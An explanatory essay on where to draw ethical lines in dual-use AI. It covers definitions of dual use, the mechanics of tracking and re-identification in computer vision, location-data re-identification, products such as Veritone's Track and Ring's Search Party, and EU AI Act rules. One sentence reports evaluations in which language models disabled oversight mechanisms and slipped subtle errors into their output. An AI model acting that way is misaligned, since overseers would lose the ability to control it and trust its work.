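# Where to draw ethical lines when developing AI capabilities that can both help and harm

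## Dual-use AI research and the points where a line can be drawn

Research or technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The term comes from export control, the branch of law that restricts what firms may sell abroad, and has since spread to biology and artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI methods are strongly dual-use. For example, software that finds patterns in images can work in much the same way for a hospital as for an army. Developers of such methods have to decide what to make, whom to give it to and which uses to forbid, often well before anyone knows what the uses will be.

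### Two senses of the term

In its older sense, "dual use" means having both civilian and military uses. *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”* (Forge, 2009) finds the term in a 1993 report on weapons of mass destruction by the US Office of Technology Assessment, and quotes a similar 2004 definition from the US National Research Council: technologies for civilian application that also have military uses. The European Union's 2021 export regulation keeps this sense. It covers items, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes, and it includes anything that could help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) compares this definition with three others. Export offices can apply it, but Hähnel objects that it settles which items are regulated without explaining what they have in common.

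Ethicists mostly use the term "dual-use" differently. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) distinguishes between good and harmful uses, and the researcher's dilemma is that an attempt to do good may give other people the means to do harm. One of the paper's main cases is a team of Australian scientists who tried to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, which periodically overrun parts of the country, and accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated animals. The worry was that somebody might do the same to smallpox.

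Military uses of research are not always harmful, and harmful uses are not always military. Miller and Selgelid imagine a drug supplier that spreads a disease to sell the cure, which is harmful but not military. They also imagine an army in a just war that studies how an enemy's airborne pathogen would spread, purely to protect people against it, which is military but arguably good. A developer who rejected only military customers would turn away the army's protective research and accept the drug supplier.

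Policy moved in the ethicists' direction with the same 2004 National Research Council report. Earlier rules had tried to stop the spread of materials and technologies, but the report treated research itself as the concern, according to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*. Miller (2018), in *Concept of Dual Use*, later listed three definitions of the term. One contrasts military with civilian purposes, another contrasts benefits with harms from weapons of mass destruction, and the broadest contrasts benefits with harms that either come from weapons or occur on a large scale. Miller prefers the broadest because some dangerous biology needs neither a weapon nor a military purpose. His reason applies even more strongly to AI. For example, a camera network that city police use to follow the mayor's critics involves no weapon or army, but it plainly belongs in the discussion.

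### Why "anything can be misused" is not enough

Nearly everything has some bad use: scissors can stab, and fertiliser can go into a bomb. Forge argues that if the mere possibility of a bad use were enough, the category would be "unmanageably large" and nobody could hope to regulate what was in it. Such a broad label also wouldn't help someone decide what to build, because it would fit both scissors and smallpox research and give no reason to treat them differently. A useful definition needs a further criterion, and the candidates in the literature are how bad the harm would be, how directly the work enables it, and how likely it is that someone will do it.

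Severity is the easiest criterion to state. Miller's preferred definition covers any large-scale harm. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) rates severity on five counts for research on AI systems that deceive people: the magnitude of the possible harm, whether it could be undone, how many people it would reach, whether it would fall on those least able to protect themselves, and how many of five general ethical principles it would compromise. The worst rating sets the level of precaution, which ranges from ordinary documentation to outside security audits and notice to a regulator. Averaging the ratings would class a project as moderate even if it were catastrophic on one count and harmless on the other four.

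Directness concerns how much work remains for the person who wants to do harm. *Dual use in the 21st century* (Ienca and Vayena, 2018) quotes the World Health Organization's definition of worrying research, which depends on directness because it covers research that aims at benefit but "might easily be misapplied to do harm". Forge gives the example of a technique for spraying a bacterium that controls gypsy moths. The anthrax bacterium is so similar that a hostile group could spray it instead with little or no further research. Hähnel lists gene editing among the technologies that people can misuse directly and large language models (the systems behind chatbots) among those that people misuse indirectly. His classification of language models is doubtful as a general rule, since a model that drafts a fraudulent letter on request is about as direct as a tool can be. Directness probably depends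 more on the task than on the type of system.

The definitions differ on whether the likelihood of misuse matters. Forge's definition includes it. He considers research dual use if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, and an everyday object dual use if there is a great enough threat, meaning a group that intends to use the object in an improvised weapon. Both conditions vary with time and place, so the same thing can become dual use and later stop being so. His example is scissors, which are dual use between the airport security screen and the exit from baggage claim. Starace and colleagues use five ratings, none of which estimates whether anyone will misuse the work. Their model is laboratory biosafety levels, which sort microbes by what the microbes can do, regardless of the scientist's intent.

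For AI research at an early stage, leaving likelihood out seems the safer of the two approaches. Forge's test works only if one can say roughly which groups have the means and the will to misuse the research, and nobody can list those groups for a method that anyone may download. Hähnel thinks it impossible to predict which piece of theoretical knowledge people will use, for what, or when. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, makes a related objection to judging research by what the researchers were trying to do, since much of the risk arises later, as the work circulates and others repurpose it. But a scheme that ignores likelihood will also impose precautions on work that nobody would bother to misuse.

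Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, keeps the category small by another route: he defines a predicament instead of a property. An agent faces a dual-use problem, in his sense, when

- the agent is considering a project or policy that is likely to create new scientific knowledge or spread existing knowledge;
- that knowledge has both morally desirable and morally undesirable uses;
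- the risk of undesirable use is serious enough to make it unclear whether the agent may go ahead.

Research that could both help and harm is very common, but it poses a dual-use problem only when someone, such as a scientist, a journal editor or a government, has to decide what to do about it. The threshold for a dual-use problem is vague, but any precise definition would also have to settle the moral question of where to draw the line.

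A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* argues that the focus on research "of concern" has distorted the debate and led people to neglect less immediate misuses. Surveillance could easily be neglected in this way, because its harms often build up slowly and no single project looks alarming.

### Capability, application and deployment

A capability is what a method or system can do, whatever the purpose. An application is the use of a capability by particular people for a particular purpose. Deployment means putting a system to work in a given place, on real people or things. Hähnel describes a pattern-recognition algorithm that could select military targets or, after adaptation, find cancer cells. Recognising patterns is the capability, and finding cancer cells is an application. A hospital that installs the software in its pathology department has deployed it.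 Someone can approve of the application and still object to the deployment, for example because the hospital never checked the software on its own patients.

Legislators sometimes draw the line between research and deployment. The EU's AI Act forbids companies to market or deploy systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, as Starace and colleagues stress, so a laboratory may build a deceptive system for study even if no company could lawfully deploy it.

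Choosing which capabilities to build is a moral choice, even if how much blame builders bear for other people's acts is a separate and harder question. The opposing view is that capabilities are morally neutral and only the people who apply them are responsible. Douglas quotes the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin as saying roughly this, that the use and misuse of knowledge is a matter for politicians, engineers and technologists. Douglas responds by comparing scientists to manufacturers of household cleaning agents. If the same chemicals can go into illicit drugs, most people think the manufacturer should consider that before deciding what to sell and to whom. Scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, which suggests that scientists should consider misuse too. Douglas says the comparison yields only a presumption, but that is enough to bring the decision to build under moral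 judgment.

Some AI capabilities need far less adaptation than others to become harmful, as a case from drug discovery shows. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported on a model that proposes new molecules for medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. As a thought experiment, they changed it to favor toxic molecules instead. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods in cancer research, the model took less than six hours to produce tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. The researchers made none of the molecules and withheld the operational detail. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper, which one of the university's academics co-wrote, as a "wake-up call" for people who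 use AI to find drugs.

According to the review, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the model, but not that the new molecules were as poisonous as predicted, since nobody made or tested one. Actual harm was still a long way off, because someone would have to produce the substance and then use it. The model was easy to redirect because a system can avoid toxic molecules only if it can predict which ones are likely to be toxic, and the same ability can be used to find them. The designers could not have removed the harmful use without also removing the safety feature. It is easier to draw a line for Hähnel's algorithm, because a program trained on tissue slides will not identify military vehicles until someone retrains it on different pictures, and people can refuse to take that step.

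### Misuse, accident and use that works as intended

Most writing on dual use is about deliberate misuse. Miller and Selgelid distinguish original users, who do the research or use it for its intended purpose, from secondary users, who use it for another. In the typical example, a secondary user such as a terrorist group misuses the research.

Research can cause harm that nobody intended. In 2014, an incomplete laboratory procedure left anthrax spores alive and exposed workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to them, according to The Conversation's *Defining dual use research*. Similarly, AI systems can behave harmfully without being asked to. Starace and colleagues cite evaluations in which language models disabled oversight mechanisms or introduced subtle errors into their output, although no one had trained them to deceive.

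An AI system can also cause harm by doing exactly what its buyer wanted, without being stolen or malfunctioning. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) discusses such harm to minorities under pervasive surveillance, migrants whose freedom is restricted by biometric identification, and civilians living where armies automate their targeting.

*Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* uses "misuse" for any unethical or malicious application, civilian or military. This broad definition has the merit of not exempting governments, but it blurs a practical difference. A developer can restrict access to guard against hostile outsiders, and use testing and safeguards to guard against accidents. Neither measure helps when the paying customer causes the harm, and better accuracy may make that harm worse.

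Judgments about this kind of harm also depend more on contested values. Almost everyone agrees that an anthrax attack is bad, but people sincerely disagree about police surveillance and arms. Forge counts every new weapon as a bad use, even one that a friendly state develops for its defence, and he acknowledges that he assumes this without argument. On his view, a technology whose only purpose is weaponry is simply bad and raises no question of dual use. Someone who thinks national defence is legitimate will see both good and bad uses of the same technology, and therefore a dual-use problem.

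### Where a developer can draw the line

A developer has five main places at which to draw a line.

- **Choice of project:** a laboratory can decline to develop a capability, or decline the money of a funder whose purposes it rejects.
- **Training data:** it can keep out of the material from which a system learns whatever a harmful application would need.
- **Release:** it can publish a finished system or the research behind it in full, in part, late or never.
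- **Access:** it can admit only approved users, as UK Biobank, a store of health data for research, does when it vets requests for its data, the stage at which *Consent and its discontents* locates its power to prevent harmful uses.
- **Permitted use:** it can forbid particular applications by licence or contract, whoever the user may be.

Institutions already make many choices about dual-use research without thinking of them as ethical lines. Sahoo and colleagues observe that universities routinely accept military grants and sign agreements with defence firms without considering where the work will end up, and treat the matter as a personal preference of individual researchers.

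Forge argues for drawing the line early. If a regulator fails to control the supply of an object on one occasion, the failure is limited to that occasion, but once people know how to make a weapon, they know it for good. A trained AI model is a product, like the object, but anyone who has the file can easily copy it, so releasing it publicly is more like publishing a discovery than selling a tool. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, also calls for measures early in the research process because AI is so difficult to govern.

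Drawing a line early also sacrifices more, since a laboratory that refuses a project forgoes its benefits as well as preventing its harms. Douglas distinguishes two ways of dealing with a dual-use problem. Researchers can resolve it by assessing the likely uses and deciding on that basis whether to proceed, or escape it by preventing misuse while leaving the good uses intact. Limits on access and permitted use are attempts at escape. Evidence is needed to establish whether they work in practice, and the drug-discovery model suggests that escape will sometimes be impossible within the system itself.

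Where the helpful uses of an AI capability cannot be separated from the harmful ones, somebody has to weigh them against each other and has to know which benefits can justify which harms. For instance, could help for a hospital's patients justify a loss of freedom for people monitored with the same software? A further question is whether the answer changes when the possible harm is human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

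## How identification and tracking work in computer vision

Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. A biologist's animal counter, a driverless car and a police search of camera footage can share much of the same software. In each case the software performs several separate tasks, and how those tasks fit together partly determines whether a developer can offer one and refuse another.

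### From finding a person to naming one

Suppose a railway station has cameras at its entrances and on its platforms. Software can perform six tasks on the pictures:

- Detection is finding where things are in an image, usually by drawing a box around each one.
- Recognition is deciding what kind of thing is in a box, such as a person, a suitcase or a dog.
- Verification is checking whether a person is the one individual they claim to be. A gate that compares a passenger's face with the photo on her own travel pass does this with a single comparison.
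- Identification is deciding which individual is in the image by searching a set of known individuals, such as a list of wanted people.
- Tracking is following the same individual through time, with or without a name. In its simplest form it stays within one camera's view.
- Re-identification is matching an individual in one camera's pictures to the same individual in another's.

Detection and recognition usually happen together. A typical detector gives each box a label, such as pedestrian or vehicle, and often a confidence score (Ma, Hu and colleagues, *Beyond the Survey*, 2026). The other four tasks normally start from a detector's boxes. Tracking and identification can each be done without the other. Software can follow "person 17" across a platform without knowing who she is, and one photograph may be enough to identify someone.

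"Identification" can mean working out what a thing is or who someone is. *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (Zulfqar, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) covers both identifying objects in pictures and using biometrics to establish a person's identity. The two raise different moral questions. When a car's software identifies what is in the road, the main worry is that it will get the answer wrong and the car will hit someone. When a government wants to know who attended a demonstration, a correct answer may do more harm than a wrong one. Recognising kinds of things doesn't by itself reveal a name, but it can still be harmful, since the kind could be an ethnic group or a military target.

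### How a tracker follows someone

Most trackers work by "tracking-by-detection", which means finding the objects in every frame of a video and then joining the boxes into paths, or tracks. Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, started with a simple tracker from 2016 called SORT and tested improvements to it one part at a time. Their final version goes through roughly these steps for each frame:

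1. **Detect.** A detector draws a box around each person and gives it a confidence score.
2. **Predict.** For each existing track, the software estimates where the person's box should be now. It uses a Kalman filter, a method for combining a forecast with an imprecise measurement. The filter stores the box's centre, width and height and how fast each is changing, and it assumes constant speed. If the centre was at pixel 300 and moving right at 5 pixels a frame, the prediction is 305.
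3. **Compare.** The software scores every new box against every track, by position and by appearance.
4. **Match.** A procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the set of one-to-one pairings with the lowest total mismatch, and the tracker rejects pairs that are too far apart. Confident detections go first. A second round tries the doubtful ones, which often show people who are partly hidden.
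5. **Update.** Each matched box corrects the position and speed of its track. A box with no match can start a new track, which counts as confirmed after two frames. A track with no match continues on prediction alone for about a second, and then the tracker drops it.

The position score in step 3 is the overlap between the predicted box $A$ and the detected box $B$, divided by the total area they cover:

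$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For example, two boxes might each be 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, with one 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the score is about 0.67. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0.

A neural network turns the picture inside each box into a list of numbers called an appearance vector. Similar pictures should produce similar vectors. The tracker stores one vector per track and, after each match, replaces it with a blend of 90% old and 10% new, so that one bad picture doesn't change it much. The best way Yang and colleagues found to combine position and appearance was a weighted sum.

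None of these steps involves a name. If a woman walks behind a pillar for half a second, the tracker will probably use its prediction to keep following her, but if she leaves for five minutes, it will treat her as a new person when she returns.

### How accurate trackers are

Yang and colleagues mainly report HOTA, a score out of 100 that combines how well a tracker finds people with how consistently it links the boxes of the same person. It isn't the percentage of people tracked correctly. They tested on three video collections: pedestrians in streets and shopping malls (MOT17), dense crowds (MOT20) and groups of similar-looking dancers (DanceTrack).

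| Information used for matching | Pedestrians | Dense crowds | Dancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 68.53 | 64.95 | 31.59 |
| Position only | 68.62 | 68.26 | 60.17 |
| Both | 68.94 | 68.42 | 62.85 |
| Both, with a second matching round | 69.35 | 68.58 | 63.27 |

These figures may slightly overstate performance because they come from validation videos, which the researchers also used to choose between designs. But the test was stricter than usual in that Yang and colleagues used separate videos for training and testing. Earlier work on the two pedestrian collections often trained on the first half of a video and tested on the second, with many of the same people in both halves.

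The final tracker could find the dancers but still often confused one with another, scoring about 81 for detection but only about 50 for linking the boxes correctly. This is a serious problem if someone later relies on a track as a record of where one person went.

Within a single camera's view, trackers can follow people mostly by position. Adding appearance raised scores by less than half a point on the two pedestrian collections and by less than three points on the dancers. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey of the field, reports similarly small gains of 0.4% and 0.7% on the pedestrian collections, although every high-performing method it covers uses an appearance model. A designer who only wanted to count people crossing a station hall could therefore leave appearance out and lose little accuracy, and the system would then store nothing that could be used to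 match those people elsewhere.

Good tracking depends heavily on good detection, because a tracker cannot link a person the detector has missed. Ma and colleagues varied one component at a time and found that better detectors improved results by more than 10%, while better ways of linking boxes improved them by less than 5%. The difference probably depends on the footage. Yang and colleagues used the same type of detector throughout and gained ten points on the dancers by improving the rest of the tracker, but only about two in dense crowds. Either way, someone who publishes a better pedestrian detector also improves the trackers that other people build on it, whatever those trackers are for.

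### Matching people across cameras

When a person leaves one camera's view and appears in another's several minutes later, position is no longer useful and the system has to rely mostly on appearance. Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues (2025) describe the standard method in *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification*. An operator supplies a picture of a person (the query), and the software searches a collection of pictures from other cameras (the gallery). It computes a vector for every picture and measures the distance between the query's vector and each gallery picture's vector. The gallery pictures with the smallest distances are the most likely matches.

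Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the query is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and the gallery holds picture A at (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) and picture B at (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). The straight-line distance is about 0.14 to A and 1.14 to B, so A is the better match. Some picture is always nearest, even if the person never passed the second camera, so the system also needs a maximum distance beyond which it reports no match.

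These distances are meaningful only because of how engineers train the network. One common method uses three pictures at a time, two of the same person and one of somebody else. Training adjusts the network until the two pictures of the same person are closer together than either is to the third. This doesn't require anyone's name, only labels that show which pictures are of the same person. Newer methods can learn from unlabelled footage. They have usually been less accurate, but Asperti and colleagues say the gap is narrowing, which would make such systems cheaper to build.

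A full multi-camera tracker combines the two procedures. *State-aware Re-identification Feature for Multi-target Multi-camera Tracking* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that built tracks within each camera and then grouped tracks from different cameras by their appearance vectors. The system also estimated which way a person was facing and whether something was blocking the view, because a person's back can look very different from their front. The team tested it on a dataset of footage from Duke University that the dataset's creators later withdrew.

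Re-identification doesn't require a clear view of the face. For *Multi-modal Multi-platform Person Re-Identification* (2025), Ha, Jiang and colleagues released pictures of 1,930 people for researchers to practise matching. The pictures came from 14 ground and drone cameras, including infrared and thermal ones, and every face was blurred. The blurring protects participants from an ordinary face search, but the dataset would be useless if the blurring prevented matching altogether.

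Re-identification relies heavily on clothing, so a match may fail once someone changes their coat. *Using Auxiliary Information for Person Re-Identification* (Fernando, Fookes and colleagues, 2022) proposes that systems also use tattoos, voice, habitual movements, and the logos on clothes and bags. A system that matches tattoos could recognise the same person years later, and at that point re-identification differs from identification mainly in whether anyone has recorded the person's name.

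Asperti and colleagues say the best methods score almost as high as the standard tests allow. They also warn that models fit their training data too closely and perform poorly in new places and on new people. Test scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a system will work in a city whose cameras, weather and clothing differ from those in the training images.

### Why small error rates produce many false alerts

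Face identification can use the same nearest-distance method, with vectors computed from faces and a gallery of named entries. Even software with a very low error rate can make mistakes in a large search, because each comparison is another chance to be wrong.

Suppose some software has a false-match rate of one in a million, meaning that it wrongly declares a match once in every million comparisons between different people. The station uses it to compare 100,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000. That makes a billion comparisons, so the expected number of false alerts is:

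$$100{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$$

Now suppose ten people on the list walk through and the software identifies nine of them. Staff receive about 1,009 alerts, of which nine, or about one in 110, are correct. Although the software identified 90% of the listed people who walked through, a guard who stops someone because of an alert will almost always stop the wrong person.

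Verification avoids this problem because the gate makes only one comparison per passenger. Even if 100,000 passengers a day all carried stolen passes, the gate would wrongly accept one of them about every ten days.

The operator of a watchlist can reduce false alerts by shortening the list or by requiring a closer match. If the list held only 100 names, including the same ten people, there would be about ten false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be right. Requiring a closer match also means missing more of the people on the list. With 10,000 names, the false-match rate would have to fall to about nine in a billion for half the alerts to be right, even if the software still found nine people out of ten.

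The calculation assumes one search per passer-by, and tracking helps make that possible. At 25 frames a second, someone in view for four seconds appears in 100 frames. Searching the list with every frame would create many more chances for error, although the errors would tend to repeat because the frames are so alike. A tracker groups the 100 frames as one person, so the system can pick the clearest and search once.

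### How a nameless track becomes a name

A track is a list of places and times labeled with an arbitrary number. Suppose person 17 buys coffee with a bank card at 8:14. Anyone with both the track and the payment record can work out her name and link it to the whole track, including which train she arrived on and whom she stood beside before she bought the coffee. A single face match would also link her name to the track. But if the tracker had confused her with another passenger at 8:10, the track would link her name to a stranger's earlier movements.

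Other kinds of location data can also reveal people's identities. New York taxi records contained no passengers' names, but paparazzi photographs often showed the number of the cab a celebrity was using. According to *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, people could combine the two to trace celebrities' journeys. Home and work addresses can also link records to people. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites research by Zang and colleagues in which someone who knew those addresses could have identified up to 35% of a phone network's users from the two antennas each person used most.

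In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues measured how few points it takes to single someone out in phone records. The records covered 15 months and 1.5 million people, who lived in a small European country according to *mobile phone use patterns new* (2013), a blog post about the study. Each time someone made or received a call or text, the operator recorded which of about 6,500 antennas the phone had used. This produced around 114 records a month per person. The researchers took random points from a person's trace, each a place and an hour, and checked whether any other trace contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of the people.

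Making the data coarser reduced uniqueness surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of resolution, so if that rule held exactly, data ten times coarser would keep about four-fifths of its uniqueness.

A unique trace in a dataset doesn't by itself reveal a person's name. To find a person's trace, an observer must know where they were at four particular times, which can be easy to learn from social media posts or by watching them. The observer can then read all the other points in the trace.

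Critics objected that people look unique only because the datasets are small, and one of them, El Emam, estimated that just 1% would be unique among about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of records from a million people. When they applied El Emam's method to a sample of 200,000, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true figure was about 70%. His method unrealistically assumes that everyone who isn't unique matches exactly one other person.

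Farzanehfar and colleagues, one of whom also led the original study, use a statistical model to estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. Their minimum estimate, which relies on fewer assumptions, is 22% with four points and 87% with five. The exact percentage for a whole country is therefore quite uncertain, but even the minimum is far too high to call the data anonymous.

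It's less clear how far the result applies to cameras. A camera locates people much more precisely than a phone antenna but covers a far smaller area, and a tracker in one station hall loses people when they leave. Four points from a single minute on the same platform would reveal much less than four from different days and places. The phone result becomes relevant when re-identification links tracks across a city or from one day to the next.

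### The same methods in other work

Engineers can adapt the same methods to very different subjects. Yang and colleagues took a detector trained on COCO, a collection of 328,000 photographs of common objects, and trained it further on pedestrians. COCO's categories also include zebras. A biologist who films a herd from a drone needs a detector to find the animals and a tracker to avoid counting the same one twice. She also needs re-identification to learn whether a particular zebra has survived the winter. Stripes help identify a zebra much as clothing helps identify a person, but stripes are permanent.

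For a robot or a driverless car, the prediction step matters most. It has to detect a pedestrian, estimate where she will be a second or two later, and brake if their paths would cross. It does not need her name and can delete the track once it has passed her.

An investigator looking for a suspect uses the suspect's picture as the query and the city's footage as the gallery. Fernando and colleagues point out that the same search can find a missing child, and that shops use re-identification to learn how customers move between departments. An engineer who has built a car's pedestrian tracker already has much of what the investigator needs, but would have to add a good appearance model, storage for the tracks and a picture of the person to look for.

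## Whether a moral line runs between identifying people and tracking them

A computer vision researcher might agree to build software that identifies people but refuse to build software that tracks them. Another might do the reverse, and each would have a good argument.

### The case against each task

The best argument for refusing only tracking is that a long track records how someone lives, while identification shows only who someone is at one moment. A single face match shows that a certain woman was at the station at 8:14. A month of tracks across the city would show that she goes to a cancer clinic, a mosque and a union office, and who was walking beside her. Nobody needs to suspect her of anything first, because a tracker follows everyone in view. Leaving out her name may not protect her, since a few known places can be enough to single out her track. Even if nobody learns her name,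 a guard can still remove her from the station because the system has labeled her "person 17" and can point her out.

The best argument for refusing to work on identification but not tracking is that a track does little harm until someone attaches a name to it. A name leads to an address, an employer, a criminal record and an immigration file, and so to people who have power over the person being tracked. A government that can name the faces in one photograph of a demonstration doesn't need to track anybody. A face in a gallery also stays useful for years because people can't, in practice, change their faces as they change their clothes. A lot of tracking doesn't require names at all, as when a car brakes for a pedestrian.

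Neither argument supports a line between the two tasks, because the two researchers have different systems in mind. The first imagines tracks that cross a city and last for months, and the second imagines tracks that last a few seconds in front of one camera. They would probably agree about any one system. The alarming kind of tracking depends on re-identifying people across cameras and days, which a researcher who sorts projects into "identification" and "tracking" can easily overlook.

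### Veritone's Track

Track is a commercial tool that follows people without using their faces. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* reported in May 2025 that Veritone, the video analytics company that makes it, had 400 customers for the tool, including police departments and universities. Federal prosecutors had started using it in August 2024. An investigator describes someone by body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories, and the software finds people who match and assembles a timeline of where they appear. The videos can come from police body cameras, drones, YouTube, doorbells or phones. When the article was published, Track worked only on recorded video, but Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said a live version was less than a year away.

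Queen Mary University of London traces Track to Vision Semantics, a spin-off that one of its professors founded in 2007 and whose technology Veritone bought in 2022. The university calls person re-identification "privacy preserving" and says it works without faces "or any other physical characteristics". That description doesn't fit Track, which uses body size and hair. A Veritone spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the algorithm also uses skin tone to tell people apart, although customers cannot search by it.

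Veritone's main defence is that Track uses no biometric data and so complies with privacy law. Veritone's *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest* also advertises searches for missing people and trafficking victims, and Steelberg hopes the tool will exonerate suspects as well as catch them. Jon Gacek, who runs the company's public-sector business, calls it a "culling tool" that finds the important parts of long videos. According to a product brief from Intel, Track supports human decisions and "does not perform automated identification or enforcement". Police do need help with footage. StateScoop (2024) cites estimates that they solve fewer than 10% of property crimes.

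The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects that Track gives police much the same power as face recognition. If someone wears the same boots, coat and backpack every day in winter, says ACLU attorney Nathan Wessler, following them through many saved videos is "pretty equivalent to face recognition". Police could also search footage they would once have ignored because it showed no clear faces. Wessler's colleague Jay Stanley considers Track the first product to make tracking particular people feasible at scale, and worries most about federal agencies that monitor immigrants and protesters.

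Veritone's own statements support the ACLU's account of what the tool is for. Steelberg said the idea behind Track was to help "potentially identify criminals" where the law forbids tracking their faces. On an older product page, Veritone says Track is capable of "uniquely identifying" people. On the newer one, it offers insight into a person's "activities and associations", which is what the researcher who refuses tracking is afraid of. Track re-identifies people without naming them, so Intel's brief can be accurate too, but a detective with a timeline can often get the name elsewhere.

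The claim that Track is equivalent to face recognition is weaker on reliability. MIT Technology Review saw a company demonstration but reported no error rates, and matching by appearance often works badly in new places. An unreliable tool could still do harm, since police could act on a false match. It was also unclear in May 2025 whether any police force had adopted Track in a place that bans face recognition. It might appeal to police in many parts of the US, where at least a dozen states have laws that limit face recognition, according to Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025).

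### Ring's Search Party

Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, advertised a feature called Search Party during the Super Bowl in February 2026. The advertisement showed AI finding a lost dog by following it through cameras across a neighbourhood. According to *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, Ring said the feature could reunite dogs with their families and track wildfires. The report does not quote Ring on whether the feature could search for people.

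Many viewers found the advertisement sinister, asked whether Ring would use the feature to track humans, and said they would turn it off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, pointed out that Ring already had a face-recognition feature, Familiar Faces, which compares people on camera with saved faces. The group thought Ring might eventually combine this with neighbourhood searches. Senator Edward Markey urged Amazon to drop Familiar Faces.

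Soon afterwards Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which runs licence-plate cameras across the United States. The partnership, which was unrelated to Search Party, would have let camera owners share footage when police asked for it. Ring said the integration would have taken more time and resources than expected. It never launched, and both companies said Flock had received no customer videos.

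The arguments against identification and tracking don't apply to a dog, which has no employer, immigration file or associations to hide. The viewers were reacting to how little Ring would have to change to search for people. It would need a model that matches people instead of dogs, but it already has the cameras and the network that connects them, and it already sells face matching. Ring may not intend to do this, but the dog owner's safety from surveillance depends more on Ring's policy than on any technical limit.

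### How European law divides the same tasks

The EU's AI Act has no separate rules for identifying and tracking. Its main categories depend on whether a system uses biometric data, whether it compares people with a database, whether those people take an active part, and whether police use it live. Biometric data are personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or walk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) work through dozens of examples. They are a draft and give only the Commission's reading of the law, but they are unusually specific:

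| System | How the Commission would treat it |
|---|---|
| A border gate compares a traveller's face with the photo in her passport | Verification, so not in the high-risk biometric class |
| The same gate also compares her face with a criminal database | Remote biometric identification, high-risk |
| Police search recorded stadium footage for an offender's face | Remote biometric identification, high-risk |
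| Police search live street cameras for faces on a list | Prohibited, unless an exception applies |
| Software looks for a fugitive's stored gait profile in camera footage | Remote biometric identification, even though the aim is tracking |
| Software follows a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket | Not biometric |

"Remote" identification means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. High-risk systems are legal under the Act, but their makers and users have extra duties. The prohibition covers only law enforcement bodies that use remote identification live in publicly accessible places, and it has three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of three specified serious crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or safety or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to locate or identify suspects in certain serious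 crimes that the Act lists. A shop that identified its customers live would be in the high-risk class instead, though other laws might forbid it.

The Act changed in July 2026, but these distinctions seem to have survived. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the recitals on prohibited practices deal only with AI-generated intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise lists two new prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026. The ban on live identification was already in force. The more important change for computer vision is that the high-risk duties on biometrics have been delayed by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Until then, police who search recorded footage by face don't have to meet those duties, although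 data protection law still applies to them.

Tracking by clothing alone is therefore outside the Act's biometric rules, but it is less certain that Track would be. The Commission exempts software that analyses material directly linked to a crime scene, even if it compares faces, as long as it doesn't match anyone against an outside database. Track would probably qualify if detectives used it only on such material. A search across a whole city for several weeks is harder to classify. Height, frame and hair colour are on the Commission's list of features that can together identify someone uniquely, and Track uses similar ones. But it compares videos with other videos and has no database of known people. A regulator might reply that the suspect's profile is itself a database, since the Commission says a database can hold a single person's data.

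The exemption for clothing fits poorly with the Commission's reasons for treating remote identification as high-risk. Its reasons are that errors may discriminate against particular groups, and that people who feel watched may stop speaking freely or attending gatherings. Software that follows people's coats could make them feel just as watched. One practical reason to keep the exemption is that a rule covering clothing would be very broad, and could apply to a system that helps a parent find a child in a red scarf at a fair. People can also take off a scarf if they know someone is using it to follow them.

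### One model in an eye and on every street corner

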